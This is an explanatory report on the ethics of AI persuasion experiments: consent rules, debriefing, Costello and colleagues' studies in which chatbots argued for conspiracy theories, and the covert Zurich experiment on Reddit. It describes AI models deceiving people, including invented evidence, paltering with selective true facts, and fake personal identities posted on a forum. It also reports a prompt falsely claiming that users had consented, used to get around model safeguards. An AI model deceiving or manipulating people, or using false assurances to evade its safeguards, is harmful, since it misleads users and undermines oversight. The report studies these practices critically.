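# Ethical limits on persuasion experiments: consent, debriefing and what they leave unmeasured about AI

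## Persuasion experiments and the rules on consent, deception and debriefing

In a persuasion experiment, researchers present people with a message or a conversation and measure how much their beliefs or actions change. Psychologists have run such studies since the first half of the twentieth century, using speeches, leaflets and films. In recent years, many researchers have used an AI language model as the persuader, which argues with each participant by text. Governments and AI companies follow the results because of fears that a chatbot could swing votes or convince large numbers of people of something false.

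Participants in persuasion experiments normally give informed consent, which means they agree to take part after hearing what the study involves and what its risks are. A committee called a review board, known at US universities as the Institutional Review Board (IRB), approves the plan beforehand. Researchers who have misled participants usually debrief them at the end, telling them what the study was about and what in it was false.

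These duties make some experiments hard to run and others impossible. A team testing whether an AI can turn people against a vaccine has to consider whether it is acceptable to do that to anyone, even briefly. If researchers want to study how people respond when they don't know they are in a study, they cannot get their consent beforehand. Researchers disagree about how much these limits prevent them from learning, partly because some descriptions of what the rules require are imprecise.

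### The steps of a typical experiment

Most AI persuasion experiments follow much the same order.

1. The participant, often someone on a paid online panel, reads a description of the study and agrees to take part. Informed consent applies here. So do the rules on deception, because the description is where researchers are most likely to hold something back.
2. The participant rates a belief, for instance agreement with a claim on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers now hold a record of someone's political or medical opinions and must protect it.
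3. A computer assigns the participant at random to the persuasive conversation or to a comparison, such as a chat on an unrelated subject. Chance decides who bears the risk, so the riskier condition has to be acceptable for anyone who might land in it.
4. The model argues over several exchanges for the position that the researchers gave it. The duty to limit harm covers what the model claims, and the participant may leave at any time.
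5. The participant rates the same belief again.
6. The researchers debrief the participant.

The comparison group is needed because people's ratings drift even without persuasion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that average agreement rises from 40 to 52 in the persuasion group and from 40 to 42 in the comparison group. The conversation's persuasive efficacy, meaning how far it moves beliefs compared with a baseline, is 12 − 2 = 10 points. If the researchers ask again after the debriefing and the averages are 45 and 42, the residual effect is 3 points.

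Researchers have to delay debriefing until after any measurement it would spoil. To learn whether a false belief lasts a month on its own, they would have to leave people uncorrected for a month. If they correct everyone on the day of the experiment, a later survey can only measure what remains of the belief after correction.

Some participants also drop out before the debriefing, for example by closing the browser, so they see the falsehood but not the correction. Greene, de Saint Laurent and colleagues (2022), in *Best practices for ethical conduct of misinformation research*, suggest a prominent exit button that leads straight to the full debriefing. For studies in several parts, they suggest sending a debriefing link to everyone who took the first part.

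Researchers can leave information out of the description in step 1 without deceiving participants. Northwestern University's *Guidance for Research Involving Deception or Incomplete Disclosure* (2023), a local board's own rulebook, distinguishes deception, which involves false information, from incomplete disclosure, where the description is true but too general to reveal the aim. In one of its examples of deception, which is close to the AI case, participants believe they are working with another person when the partner is a computer program. Presenting invented material as real, such as a made-up journal article, is also deception. By that standard, an AI that cites fabricated statistics deceives the participant even if the consent form was accurate about everything else. A consent form that describes the study as "a conversation about current affairs" and omits the persuasion is incomplete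 disclosure.

### The Belmont principles

American rules on research with people rest on three principles set out in the Belmont Report, which a national commission published in 1979. The commission was created largely because of the Tuskegee scandal, in which the US Public Health Service observed Black men with syphilis for forty years without treating them or telling them the truth.

Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves, and protecting those who are less able to. Informed consent is its main application. Beneficence means avoiding harm and maximizing the balance of benefit over harm, which in practice means weighing a study's risks against what researchers might learn from it. In a persuasion experiment, a false belief that outlasts the study counts as a harm. Justice concerns who carries the burdens of research and who enjoys its benefits. It would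 count against testing manipulative chatbots on lonely or confused people simply because they are easy to recruit and persuade.

The report allows incomplete disclosure if the research truly needs it, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and there is an adequate plan for debriefing "when appropriate". Much of the later rulemaking repeats this compromise, including that vague qualifier.

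### What the Common Rule allows

The Common Rule is the policy that US federal agencies share on human research. Its text is Title 45, Part 46 of the federal regulations, published as *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition. Its definitions easily cover an AI persuasion experiment. A human subject is a living individual about whom an investigator obtains information through intervention or interaction, and intervention includes manipulating a person's environment for research purposes.

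Belmont's principles reappear in the criteria for approval. A review board must find that the researchers have minimised the risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the benefits and the importance of the knowledge, and that the selection of participants is equitable. In one respect, the rule is more permissive of research on harmful persuasion than its reputation suggests, because the board should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge as a risk of the research. A board weighing a study of AI propaganda may therefore count the importance of the finding in the study's favour, but should not count the chance that a propagandist will later learn from it against the study.

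Nearly all the other rules depend on whether a study poses minimal risk. A study meets that standard when the probability and magnitude of the harm or discomfort it is likely to cause are no greater than those "ordinarily encountered in daily life" or in routine examinations and tests. People have long disagreed about whose daily life should be the benchmark. CTSpedia's *What Makes Some Research "Minimal Risk?"* gives a medical example: if the benchmark is the life of seriously ill patients, for whom invasive procedures are routine, they could end up with less protection than healthy people. A similar problem can arise in persuasion studies. Greene and colleagues caution against overstating the danger of a single exposure in a study, since people encounter advertising and misleading news all the time. But if the benchmark for someone who already spends evenings on conspiracy forums is those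 forums, almost any conversation would count as minimal risk. A benchmark based on the general population avoids that result.

A researcher who wants to conceal something has two legal routes.

The lighter option is the exemption for benign behavioural interventions, which frees a study from most of the Common Rule. The participants must be adults who agree in advance to the intervention and to the collection of data. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless and not physically invasive. It must also be unlikely to have a significant adverse lasting impact, and the investigator must have no reason to think that participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. In addition, either the researchers must record the data so that nobody can readily identify the participants, or disclosure of the data must not damage them, or a board must carry out a limited review of privacy. The regulation's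 examples are mild, such as playing an online game or solving puzzles in a noisy room.

This exemption can cover deception only if participants agree to take part after learning that they will be "unaware of or misled regarding the nature or purposes of the research". SACHRP, the committee that advises the US health department on these rules, reasons in its *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017) that board review would add little where the risk is low and advance agreement already respects autonomy. UC Santa Barbara circulates an example in which customers encounter one of two common tipping policies and then fill in an anonymous survey. The study qualifies because they know in advance that it includes deception and that they will learn certain details only at the end.

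If participants agree in advance to be deceived, an experiment that argues them into a falsehood can meet the exemption's condition on deception, but the condition about "significant adverse lasting impact" still applies. The study has a fair claim to the exemption if debriefing reliably removes the false belief, but not if a sizeable effect persists on a subject like medicine. The evidence on debriefing therefore bears directly on which studies are lawful without full review. Local boards can be stricter still. UNC Charlotte's *Exemption Category 3 Guidance* (2023) requires that the withheld information be unlikely to affect willingness to take part, and bars researchers from misleading anyone about something that could be substantively upsetting.

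The heavier route runs through a board that waives or alters consent. Waiving means doing without it. Altering means leaving out or changing some of the standard elements, such as the explanation of the study's purpose. In either case the board must find and document that

- the research involves no more than minimal risk;
- researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver or alteration;
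- if the study uses identifiable information, they could not practicably do it with anonymous information;
- the change will not adversely affect the participants' rights and welfare;
- participants will receive additional pertinent information afterwards, "whenever appropriate".

A board that alters consent instead of waiving it must keep the general requirements, including that people receive what a reasonable person would want to know before deciding whether to take part. On a strict reading, this bars researchers from using an alteration to hide a fact that would have made a reasonable person refuse.

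A covert field experiment, which studies people in their ordinary surroundings without their knowledge, can rely only on the waiver, because the benign exemption requires participants to have agreed to take part. Its defenders can argue that it meets the practicability condition because asking for consent would change the behaviour under study. They would still have to satisfy the conditions on risk and on rights and welfare separately.

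### Who has to follow these rules

The Common Rule covers human research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, and agencies may not spend federal funds on human research that fails to comply. Each agency has to adopt the rule separately. AmeriCorps, the federal volunteering agency, was not part of the original rule in 1991 and adopted it only in 2024.

Universities usually go further than the law requires. Many send all research with human participants to their review board, whoever funds it. A professor with private funding may therefore face the same review as a colleague with a federal grant, although the obligation comes from the university. Many journals also ask authors to confirm that a board approved the work, but they rarely check what participants were told afterwards. Greene and colleagues found no mandatory journal policies on reporting debriefing, and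 put the responsibility on authors.

A private company that takes no federal money for a study and does not need a regulator's approval for the product is generally outside the Common Rule. State law can still cover it, since the Common Rule leaves such laws in force. Maryland, for example, applies the federal standards to human research regardless of funding. Elsewhere, a company may use its own review board, as Google DeepMind does, or no board at all. The Common Rule also defines research as systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, so a company that tests two versions of a chatbot only to see which sells more subscriptions can argue that the test is not research.

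The European Union has no single statute on behavioural experiments, and ethics review comes from national law, universities and funders. But the General Data Protection Regulation applies to companies and universities alike, whoever funds the study, and it gives special protection to data on political opinions and religious or philosophical beliefs. An experimenter who records an identifiable person's view on immigration needs explicit consent or another legal ground, such as the regulation's provision for research under safeguards. An American company could run the same study with its own money without having to follow any federal research rule. Because the regulation protects personal data, it no longer applies once a study's records are truly anonymous, and it has little to do with whether the chatbot told the truth.

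### What psychologists demand of each other

The ethics code of the American Psychological Association (APA) is more explicit about deception than the federal rule. Under the 2017 version, psychologists may use deception only if the study's significant prospective value justifies it and effective alternatives without deception are not feasible. They may not deceive participants about research reasonably expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain any deception as early as is feasible, preferably at the end of the person's participation and no later than the end of data collection, and they must let participants withdraw their data.

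A separate standard covers debriefing whether or not a study used deception. It requires psychologists to offer participants a prompt opportunity to learn about the nature, results and conclusions of the research, and to take reasonable steps to correct any misconceptions they know participants have. Psychologists may delay or withhold this information for scientific or humane reasons if they act to reduce the risk of harm. The duty to explain deception has a deadline but no such written exception.

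The code binds the association's members, and licensing boards can adopt it for the psychologists they license. It does not bind the computer scientists, economists and political scientists who also run AI persuasion studies. The association is revising the code. The Society of Addiction Psychology (2025) reported that 66 groups had commented on a first draft and that a new one would follow. APA's *Ethics Committee Presents*, a programme for its August 2026 convention, still described the text as a draft.

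### When debriefing is compulsory

No single rule makes debriefing mandatory for all experiments. The obligation depends on who is doing the research, where, and by which legal route.

| Source of the duty | When it applies | What researchers owe afterwards | Room for exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Rule, consent waived or altered (eCFR) | Covered research that needs board approval | Additional pertinent information | "Whenever appropriate", which the board decides |
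| Common Rule, benign exemption (eCFR) | Exempt studies with adults | Nothing; the rule requires only advance agreement to deception | Not needed |
| APA code | Research by psychologists under the code | An explanation of any deception, and correction of known misconceptions | Delay or withholding for the general information |
| Local board (Northwestern University) | Research under that board | An explanation of any deception as early as is feasible | Delay in rare cases; none at all if debriefing would itself do unreasonable harm |

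Surprisingly, the federal rule allows a researcher to obtain advance agreement to deception, run an exempt study, and never explain the deception (second row). Most boards would object. Northwestern University's sample consent wording for this situation promises a full debriefing and the right to withdraw afterwards, but this is local policy and could differ elsewhere. Northwestern is less strict about incomplete disclosure. Many such studies need no debriefing unless the missing fact could have significantly influenced someone's decision to join.

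Debriefing practice is as uneven as the rules. Greene and colleagues reviewed 346 papers from 2016 to 2021 reporting studies that exposed participants to misinformation that could affect real beliefs. Only 27% of the papers reported any debriefing, and even among psychology papers the figure was about 41%. When the team asked the researchers directly, 73% of those who replied said they had debriefed participants, though only 37.5% of that group's papers mentioned it. Poor reporting therefore explains a good part of the shortfall. The 73% is probably too high, since only 31% of the researchers replied and they were describing their own conduct. Around 40% of the papers were surveys that asked people to endorse or reject a list of "myths", and judging by their emails, many of the researchers who ran these surveys did not think they were exposing anyone to misinformation.

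### The two jobs of debriefing

Athabasca University's *Principle H*, a teaching text on research ethics, quotes a definition that gives debriefing two purposes: to increase participants' understanding and to remove possible harmful effects of deception. Those effects include false beliefs and bad feelings, and in 1976 the psychologist David Holmes named a remedy for each. Dehoaxing convinces participants that what they heard was false, while desensitising helps them cope with what they have learned about themselves, such as how quickly an AI persuaded them.

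How well dehoaxing works depends on the form of the debriefing. A standard debriefing is a short, general notice that some content was false. A corrective debriefing rebuts the specific claims and usually asks participants to confirm that they understood. Greene and colleagues recommend the corrective kind for any study that uses real-world misinformation. Researchers should list each false item the person saw, explain why it is false, test understanding, and leave out items the person never saw, because these cause confusion and distrust. This is simple with a fixed set of fake headlines but much harder with an AI that generates a different argument for every participant. One prepared sheet will miss some claims and rebut others that never came up, so researchers would have to work from the individual transcripts.

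Researchers need to address distress separately from correcting false beliefs, partly because the correction can itself upset participants. According to Athabasca University's *Principle E*, the most common complaint to ethics committees about deception concerns "intensely negative reactions to being purposely misled". Greene and colleagues reject fear of upsetting people as a reason to skip debriefing, and a notice kept vague to spare participants' feelings would do little to correct the false belief. Northwestern University expects researchers who provoke negative emotions to consider steps to ease them, such as pointing participants to sources of help. It does not class these steps as debriefing in the regulatory sense, so a study can meet its formal duty to debrief and still leave participants upset.

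### Three views of the limits

Some researchers hold that even harmful persuasion can be tested if participants consent, the topic is chosen carefully and a debriefing corrects what the AI told them. They argue that an AI can then persuade people towards a conspiracy theory and the experimenters can undo the damage the same day. Others hold that only covert field tests show the real effect, because people who know they are in a study behave differently from users of a forum like Reddit, where a University of Zurich team posted AI-written arguments without telling the users. A third view is that researchers should not experiment on people without their consent, even if some facts about AI persuasion can't be learned any other way.

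## The view that safeguards make harmful persuasion testable

Supporters of safeguarded testing agree that researchers should not leave anyone believing a falsehood for the sake of a study, but they argue that harmful persuasion can be studied without doing so. Researchers can warn people at the consent stage that the study may mislead them, so anyone who objects can decline. They can keep the conversation short and rebut the AI's specific false claims before the participant leaves. If the rebuttal works, the participant has held a false belief for less than half an hour, which supporters consider less harmful than spending an evening on a conspiracy forum and receiving no correction.

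In the Belmont Report's terms, the warning serves respect for persons and the correction serves beneficence. Supporters' best argument is what such experiments can teach. Experiments in which an AI talks people out of false beliefs cannot show whether it is just as good at talking people into them, and there are decent reasons to expect either answer. True claims usually have more and better evidence behind them, which should help an honest persuader, but a dishonest one can make up whatever evidence would sound best. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) describe both possibilities in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, and researchers can find out which is right only by letting an AI argue for a falsehood. Testing remedies raises the same problem, because a company that changes its chatbot to spread fewer falsehoods has to measure how well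 the chatbot misleads people before and after the change.

Other teams have relied on similar reasoning for milder deceptions. For *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), researchers authorised an AI to lie while it steered each participant towards one answer to a question rather than another. In the prompt, they told the AI that the participant had signed a waiver acknowledging possible deception and would learn the correct answer after the conversation. (A prompt is weaker evidence than a consent form, since reassurances of this kind may also help to get a model to cooperate.)

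*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a study of how social chatbots can recover from their own errors, did not warn participants about misinformation at the consent stage, because real chatbot errors come without warning. The study's review board approved this. At the end, the experimenters told every participant which statements had been inaccurate and corrected them with a "truth sandwich", which places the false claim between two statements of the truth. They also gave participants educational material on health and nutrition and let them ask questions. A study of this kind can't use the federal exemption for benign interventions, because participants haven't agreed in advance to be deceived. Its ethical defence therefore depends on the board's judgement and the quality of the correction.

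### How Costello and colleagues set up their experiments

The fullest example comes from Costello and colleagues, a team from universities and the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. In January 2026 they released three experiments with 2,724 Americans. In July they released a revised version with a new title, a fourth experiment, 3,996 participants in total and some changed figures.

MIT's review board classed the research as exempt. The paper does not specify which exemption the board used, but the design fits the one for benign behavioural interventions, because the sessions lasted 22 to 26 minutes on average and the consent form included a warning about deception. The corrective debriefing is the main reason to think the research also met that exemption's condition on lasting harm, but the board had to decide before Study 1 could show whether the debriefing worked.

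The researchers asked each participant to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI classifier checked that the answer expressed doubt. Anyone whose answer failed the check could try again. An AI tool then condensed the theory into a short statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). Only people who rated it between 25 and 75 continued.

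A computer randomly assigned each participant to one of two arms. In the debunking arm, the AI argued against the theory. In the other arm, which the researchers call bunking, it argued for the theory. Participants knew they were chatting with an AI assistant. They could send up to ten messages and stop after two. In Studies 1 and 2, the instructions allowed the AI to lie and invent evidence in both arms.

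Costello and colleagues give a methodological reason, rather than an ethical one, for including only people with ratings between 25 and 75. Convinced believers and convinced sceptics differ in many psychological respects, so a study that talked believers out of a theory and sceptics into it would be comparing two kinds of person as well as two directions of persuasion. Undecided people can be assigned to either arm, which makes the comparison fair. The restriction also stops the AI from hardening a strong belief, but undecided people may also be the easiest to mislead. Because firm sceptics were excluded, the findings do not show whether an AI could convert them.

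The researchers let participants choose the theory, and so gave up the safeguard of limiting the experiment to harmless topics. The theories ranged from the assassination of John F. Kennedy to COVID-19 and election fraud. In the January figures for Study 1, bunking raised belief in theories about the assassination by 13.8 points and in theories about COVID-19 by 20.5. The debriefing therefore had to reverse a larger increase in belief about COVID-19, where a false belief could affect someone's health.

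### How far the conversations moved beliefs

Study 1 used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points on average when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference in size between the two effects could be due to chance, so the study did not detect an advantage for the truth.

The table gives belief changes in points on the 100-point scale. Another AI system, with web access, rated the accuracy of the persuader's claims from 0 to 100. The belief changes for Study 1 come from the July version, and the other figures come from the January version.

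| Study and model | Participants | Belief after bunking | Belief after debunking | Average accuracy, bunking | Average accuracy, debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 | 70 | 79 |
| 2: standard GPT-4o | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 | 77 | 89 |
| 3: standard GPT-4o, with an instruction to argue truthfully | 818 | +4.8 | −11.2 | 90 | 91 |

A rise of 13.6 points takes an undecided person, on average, into the 60s, which is a leaning rather than a conviction. Some people moved much further. One participant in Study 1 began at 49 on the theory that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. The AI cited supposed classified documents and laboratory findings, and the participant finished at 99 and wrote that people needed to stand up to those in power. In the January figures, 8% of people in the bunking arm and 16% in the debunking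 arm moved by 40 points or more, so debunking produced more very large changes even though the averages were close.

These studies had no group that chatted about a neutral topic, so each figure is a change from the participant's own first rating. The 25.7-point gap between the arms in Study 1 is reliable, because any drift in people's ratings would affect both arms alike. The split between the two directions is less certain. If ratings would have drifted up by 2 points anyway (an invented figure), the true effects would be 11.6 points up and 14.1 down. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) did include a neutral group, whose members discussed cats and dogs, firefighters or the American medical system, but it tested only debunking.

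Study 2 repeated the experiment with GPT-4o as OpenAI supplies it. The standard model argued for conspiracy theories just as readily, so OpenAI's safeguards did little to prevent this use. Neither effect differed significantly from that in Study 1.

In Study 3, the researchers told the standard model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking worked about as well as before, while the effect of bunking fell to 4.8 points. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the AI did not do as instructed. It tried to persuade in the assigned direction in about 85% of bunking conversations. In a typical failure, it began by advocating the theory and ended up arguing against it as it brought in accurate information. Those conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. When the researchers compared only cases in which the AI would argue for either side, bunking was still 3.2 points weaker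 than debunking.

The remaining effect came from true statements, so a fact-checker looking for false sentences would miss much of this persuasion. An AI can pick suggestive facts, leave out the context and let the participant draw the wrong conclusion, which psychologists call paltering. In the quarter of bunking conversations with the highest accuracy scores, belief still rose by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points in Studies 1, 2 and 3.

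In Study 4, Costello and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with four frontier models. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, often did not follow its instructions. Refusals protect users, but they make it harder to measure how persuasive a model can be. Suppose a hypothetical model raises belief in a theory by 14 points when it argues for the theory and has no effect when it refuses. If it refuses half the time, its average effect is 7 points, the same as that of a much less persuasive model that always complies. Someone who found a way around the refusals would get the full 14-point effect. A better consent form or debriefing would not solve this problem for researchers, because the model's refusals cause it.

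The researchers needed a bunking arm to find that standard safeguards made almost no difference to GPT-4o and that a short instruction to be truthful did make a difference. Anyone who would have forbidden the experiments has to count the loss of those findings against that decision.

### The corrective debriefing, step by step

No prepared sheet could cover every conversation, so Costello and colleagues also used an AI for the rebuttals. After the second belief rating, each person in the bunking arm went through the following steps.

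1. The participant read a written disclosure. It explained that the AI might have given false or misleading information and that the study was about how AI persuades people of both true and false things.
2. The participant affirmed, in answer to comprehension checks, that some of the AI's earlier statements were false.
3. A second AI conversation began. The researchers gave this AI the whole of the first conversation, including the instructions to the first AI. They told it to acknowledge the participant's experience without judgement, identify the false claims, correct each one with verifiable facts and offer some tools for critical thinking. It had to cover all the incorrect points in its first message, because the participant could leave after a single reply.
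4. The participant rated the theory for a third time.

In Study 1, belief fell by 19.2 points between the second rating and the third, ending 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. The January version had put the fall at 17.7 points, which fits the other figures less well than July's 19.2 does, because a rise of 13.7 followed by a fall of 17.7 leaves belief only 4 points below the start. In Study 2, according to the January version, belief fell by 14.6 points after the debriefing and ended 3.2 points below the starting level.

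Independent evidence also suggests that a conversation like this would work. *Just the Facts* ran two experiments with 2,193 American adults who believed a conspiracy theory, removing possible ingredients of successful debunking one at a time. Belief still fell by a similar amount when the researchers told participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, halved the length of the AI's replies or replaced the dialogue with one tailored message. The effect shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument.

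This suggests that a debriefing AI can still be persuasive even though it announces its purpose and the participant may read only one message from it. If one tailored message is enough, corrective debriefing could also be easy to provide. However, the people in those experiments already held their beliefs when they arrived, rather than having been misled a few minutes earlier.

The accuracy of the corrections is less clear. In Study 1, the model with its safeguards removed wrote both the original falsehoods and the rebuttals. When the same model argued against conspiracy theories in the debunking arm, the fact-checking system scored 10% of its claims below 40 out of 100. The model was allowed to lie in that arm but was told to give verifiable facts in the debriefing, so its corrections were probably more accurate. The main text of the January version gives no separate accuracy score for them.

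The debriefing instructions also focused on false claims, although much of the persuasion came from true ones. Correcting every false claim could therefore have left a misleading impression in place. But belief also fell substantially after the debriefing in Study 3, where the persuading AI had mostly made accurate claims. The correcting AI presumably supplied the missing context as well.

### Reading the third rating

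The fall in Study 1 was large, and Study 2 produced a similar one. But participants gave the third rating in the same session, just after the researchers had told them that the AI had misled them and had checked that they understood. They therefore knew which answer the researchers considered right. Some may have lowered their rating to be good participants, or out of embarrassment at having fallen for the argument. The third rating cannot distinguish these motives from a real change of mind.

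Costello and colleagues report no later follow-up in the paper's main text and no comparison group that went without the correction. The two omissions differ in importance and in how hard they would be to fix.

A later survey would show whether the false belief returns. It would raise almost no ethical difficulty, because everyone in it would already have received the correction, so ethics rules do not explain why this evidence is missing. The team would need to keep a way of contacting participants and would lose touch with some of them.

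An uncorrected group would show how much of the fall in belief comes from the debriefing. The lack of such a group matters little for the same-day result, since beliefs are unlikely to fall by 19 points on their own within a few minutes. It matters much more for claims about the following weeks, because an induced belief may fade without any help, and a before-and-after comparison would then give the debriefing too much credit. But supporters of safeguarded testing say they can avoid leaving people uncorrected for that long. Without an uncorrected group, they can show that corrected participants are doing well, but not how much the correction helped.

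Some effect of the falsehood may have remained even though belief in the bunking arm ended 5.8 points below baseline. People in that arm heard the case for the theory and then its rebuttal. People in the debunking arm heard the case against the theory without first hearing the case for it, and they finished 12.1 points below baseline, a difference of 6.3 points. In Study 2, the difference was nearly 10 points. Part of this gap could be a residual effect of the bunking, hidden because any good rebuttal pushes belief down. The debriefing could also have been a weaker form of debunking, since it had different instructions and could end sooner. To help separate these explanations, researchers could add a group that has a neutral chat first and then the same kind of rebuttal, which would not require misleading anybody.

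The main text of the January version reports the debriefing result only as an average, which doesn't show how many participants remained above their starting belief. If 80 of 100 participants ended 12 points below their starting belief and 20 ended 20 points above it, the average would be 5.6 points below baseline, close to the figure in Study 1, but a fifth of the group would leave more convinced of a falsehood than before. These numbers are invented, and the real distribution may be much better. But a review board judging lasting harm needs to know how many people stayed above their starting point, especially among the 8% whom the AI had moved by 40 points or more.

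The correction also addressed some effects less directly than others. In Study 1, bunking increased belief in other conspiracy theories that the conversation had never mentioned. It also raised trust in AI by half a point on a seven-point scale, more than debunking did. Participants answered questions about both before and after the first conversation, but after the debriefing they re-rated only the theory they had discussed, according to the published procedure for Studies 1 to 3. Learning that an AI had lied to them may well have reduced their trust in AI, perhaps below its starting level. Their wider suspicion of official accounts may also have fallen, or it may have stayed where the AI left it. Those three studies don't include the measurements needed to settle either point.

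People in the debunking arm received no correction in Studies 1 to 3. In Study 1, the AI's claims averaged 79 out of 100 for accuracy, and one in ten scored below 40. With about 40 claims per conversation across the three studies, that suggests roughly four poor claims for each participant. The AI defended the official account but was allowed to invent evidence, so some people probably left with false details in support of a sound conclusion. The APA's duty to correct known misconceptions has no exception for such details. The researchers could easily have fixed this by giving both arms the same second conversation.

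Supporters might reply that participants left better off than they arrived, because their belief in a dubious theory had fallen below its starting level. That is a fair point for many of the theories. But participants chose the theories themselves, and some conspiracies have been real. If a theory was partly true, pushing belief below its starting level would be another error. Accurate correction is therefore a better aim for a debriefing than the lowest possible belief rating.

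### Evidence on whether a correction lasts

The closest evidence on duration comes from earlier work on debunking alone. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found that when people who believed a conspiracy theory talked with an AI that argued against it, their belief fell by about 20%. The reduction was still there when the researchers contacted participants in the first of their two experiments again after 10 days and after two months.

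*Science*, which published the paper, has since attached an expression of concern to it. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the authors had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. The authors supplied a corrected analysis and report that its results match the original in direction, statistical significance and size. In September 2026, they also published corrected data, with 748 participants in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, likewise attributes the claim that the findings stand to the authors. Because *Science* was still evaluating the corrected results when it issued the notice, the two-month result is usable but provisional.

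Even if the 2024 result holds, it supports the debriefing only indirectly. Its participants had one conversation, which argued for the truth. Participants in the bunking arm have two conversations that argue in opposite directions, and their beliefs a month later depend on how much each effect has faded. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the bunking adds 14 points and the correction subtracts 20. If both effects fade by half, belief ends up 3 points below where it started. If only the correction fades by half, belief ends up 4 points above. The 2024 result makes the second outcome less likely, because it suggests that a rebuttal full of specific evidence can last. But it doesn't show how long the effect of a bunking conversation lasts after the correction.

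This evidence gives a board reviewing a similar study grounds for fair confidence that debriefing works by the end of the session, and for some optimism that its effect lasts in the weeks after. The board could reasonably approve the study on condition that the researchers correct participants in both arms and contact them again. The case for a short debriefing notice is weaker, because the encouraging results come from detailed rebuttals that an AI wrote for each person.

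### Why the researchers used mock social media posts

Costello and colleagues were not willing to induce participants to publish real social media posts, so they used mock ones, and better debriefing would not remove this limit.

A participant in a bunking conversation has agreed to take part, read a warning and will receive a correction. If the participant posts about a vaccine plot that evening, none of this applies to a friend who sees the post. The researchers don't know who that friend is. They could ask the participant to delete the post after the debriefing, but people would already have read it and perhaps passed it on.

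Supporters of safeguarded testing can consistently defend this choice, because their argument covered only harms to people who had consented and whom researchers could reach afterwards. But they must then accept a substitute for the behaviour that worries governments most. Writing a mock post carries little social risk, since no colleague or relative will see it. Some people might readily write one but never publish anything like it, and others might hold back in front of researchers but post freely at home.

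## Covert field experiments: the case for and the case against

Covert field experiments can record what people really post, which experiments with mock posts cannot. The best-known covert test of AI persuasion took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. From November 2024 to March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments in these discussions, using accounts that looked like ordinary members' accounts.

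### How the Zurich team ran the experiment

The university declined to name the researchers. They described their method in a draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Each new post went through a largely automatic process.

1. An AI model screened out posts that nobody could answer without knowledge of events after December 2023, because at least one of the models in use knew nothing later.
2. A computer randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the AI saw only the post. In the personalised condition, it also received a profile of the post's author. In the community-aligned condition, the team used a model that it had trained further on comments that had changed members' minds in the past.
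3. For the personalised condition, another model read the author's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
4. The AI wrote 16 possible replies.
5. A further model compared the replies in a knockout tournament.
6. One of the team's accounts posted the winner after a random delay of at least ten minutes.

The researchers wrote that a member of the team reviewed every comment to keep harmful or unethical content off the forum.

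Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part, but the team told the model in its profiling prompt that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data" and that it need not worry about ethics or privacy, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, interpret the line as a way around the models' safety restrictions. This false assurance is a good reason to check the similar one in the prompt for *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* against that study's consent form.

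The team started with 34 accounts. According to Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks, which hid their posts from other members, and the other 13 remained in use. The Decoder puts the total at 1,783 AI comments. Reddit later let the forum's moderators release an archive of 1,532 comments, which Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed in *How Far Did They Go?*

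Many of the comments included an invented life story. In *META*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) listed accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In a thread about sexual violence against men, one account claimed to have been a victim of statutory rape at 15. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes another that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter.

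Such claims were common. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of the archived comments claimed a social, professional or personal identity for their supposed author, and 65% appealed to first-hand experience. An AI has never worked at a shelter or survived an assault, so every claim of that kind was false.

The forum's rules also shaped what the AI argued. Any direct reply to a post must challenge at least part of the view in it, so the AI's position depended on what the member believed, and it had to find fault even with views that were true. The Decoder reports that one account blamed the West for the war in Ukraine and that another argued that people born with severe disabilities should be killed. It is hard to see how the second comment passed a review for harmful content.

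### What the success rate measured

Posters can award a symbol called a delta to replies that lead them to reconsider or modify their views. The Zurich team measured persuasion by the share of its comments that earned a delta. For comparison, it counted only direct replies to posts by the forum's human members, since replies further down a thread may agree with the poster. A human reply counted as a success if it earned a delta at any point in the discussion below it.

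The table gives the rates from *Can AI Change Your View?*, each with its 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well.

| Who wrote the comment | What the AI worked from | Share earning a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, generic | The post alone | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, personalised | The post and a profile of its author | 18% | 13–25% |
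| AI, community-aligned | The post and training on past successful comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human members | – | 3% | 2–3% |

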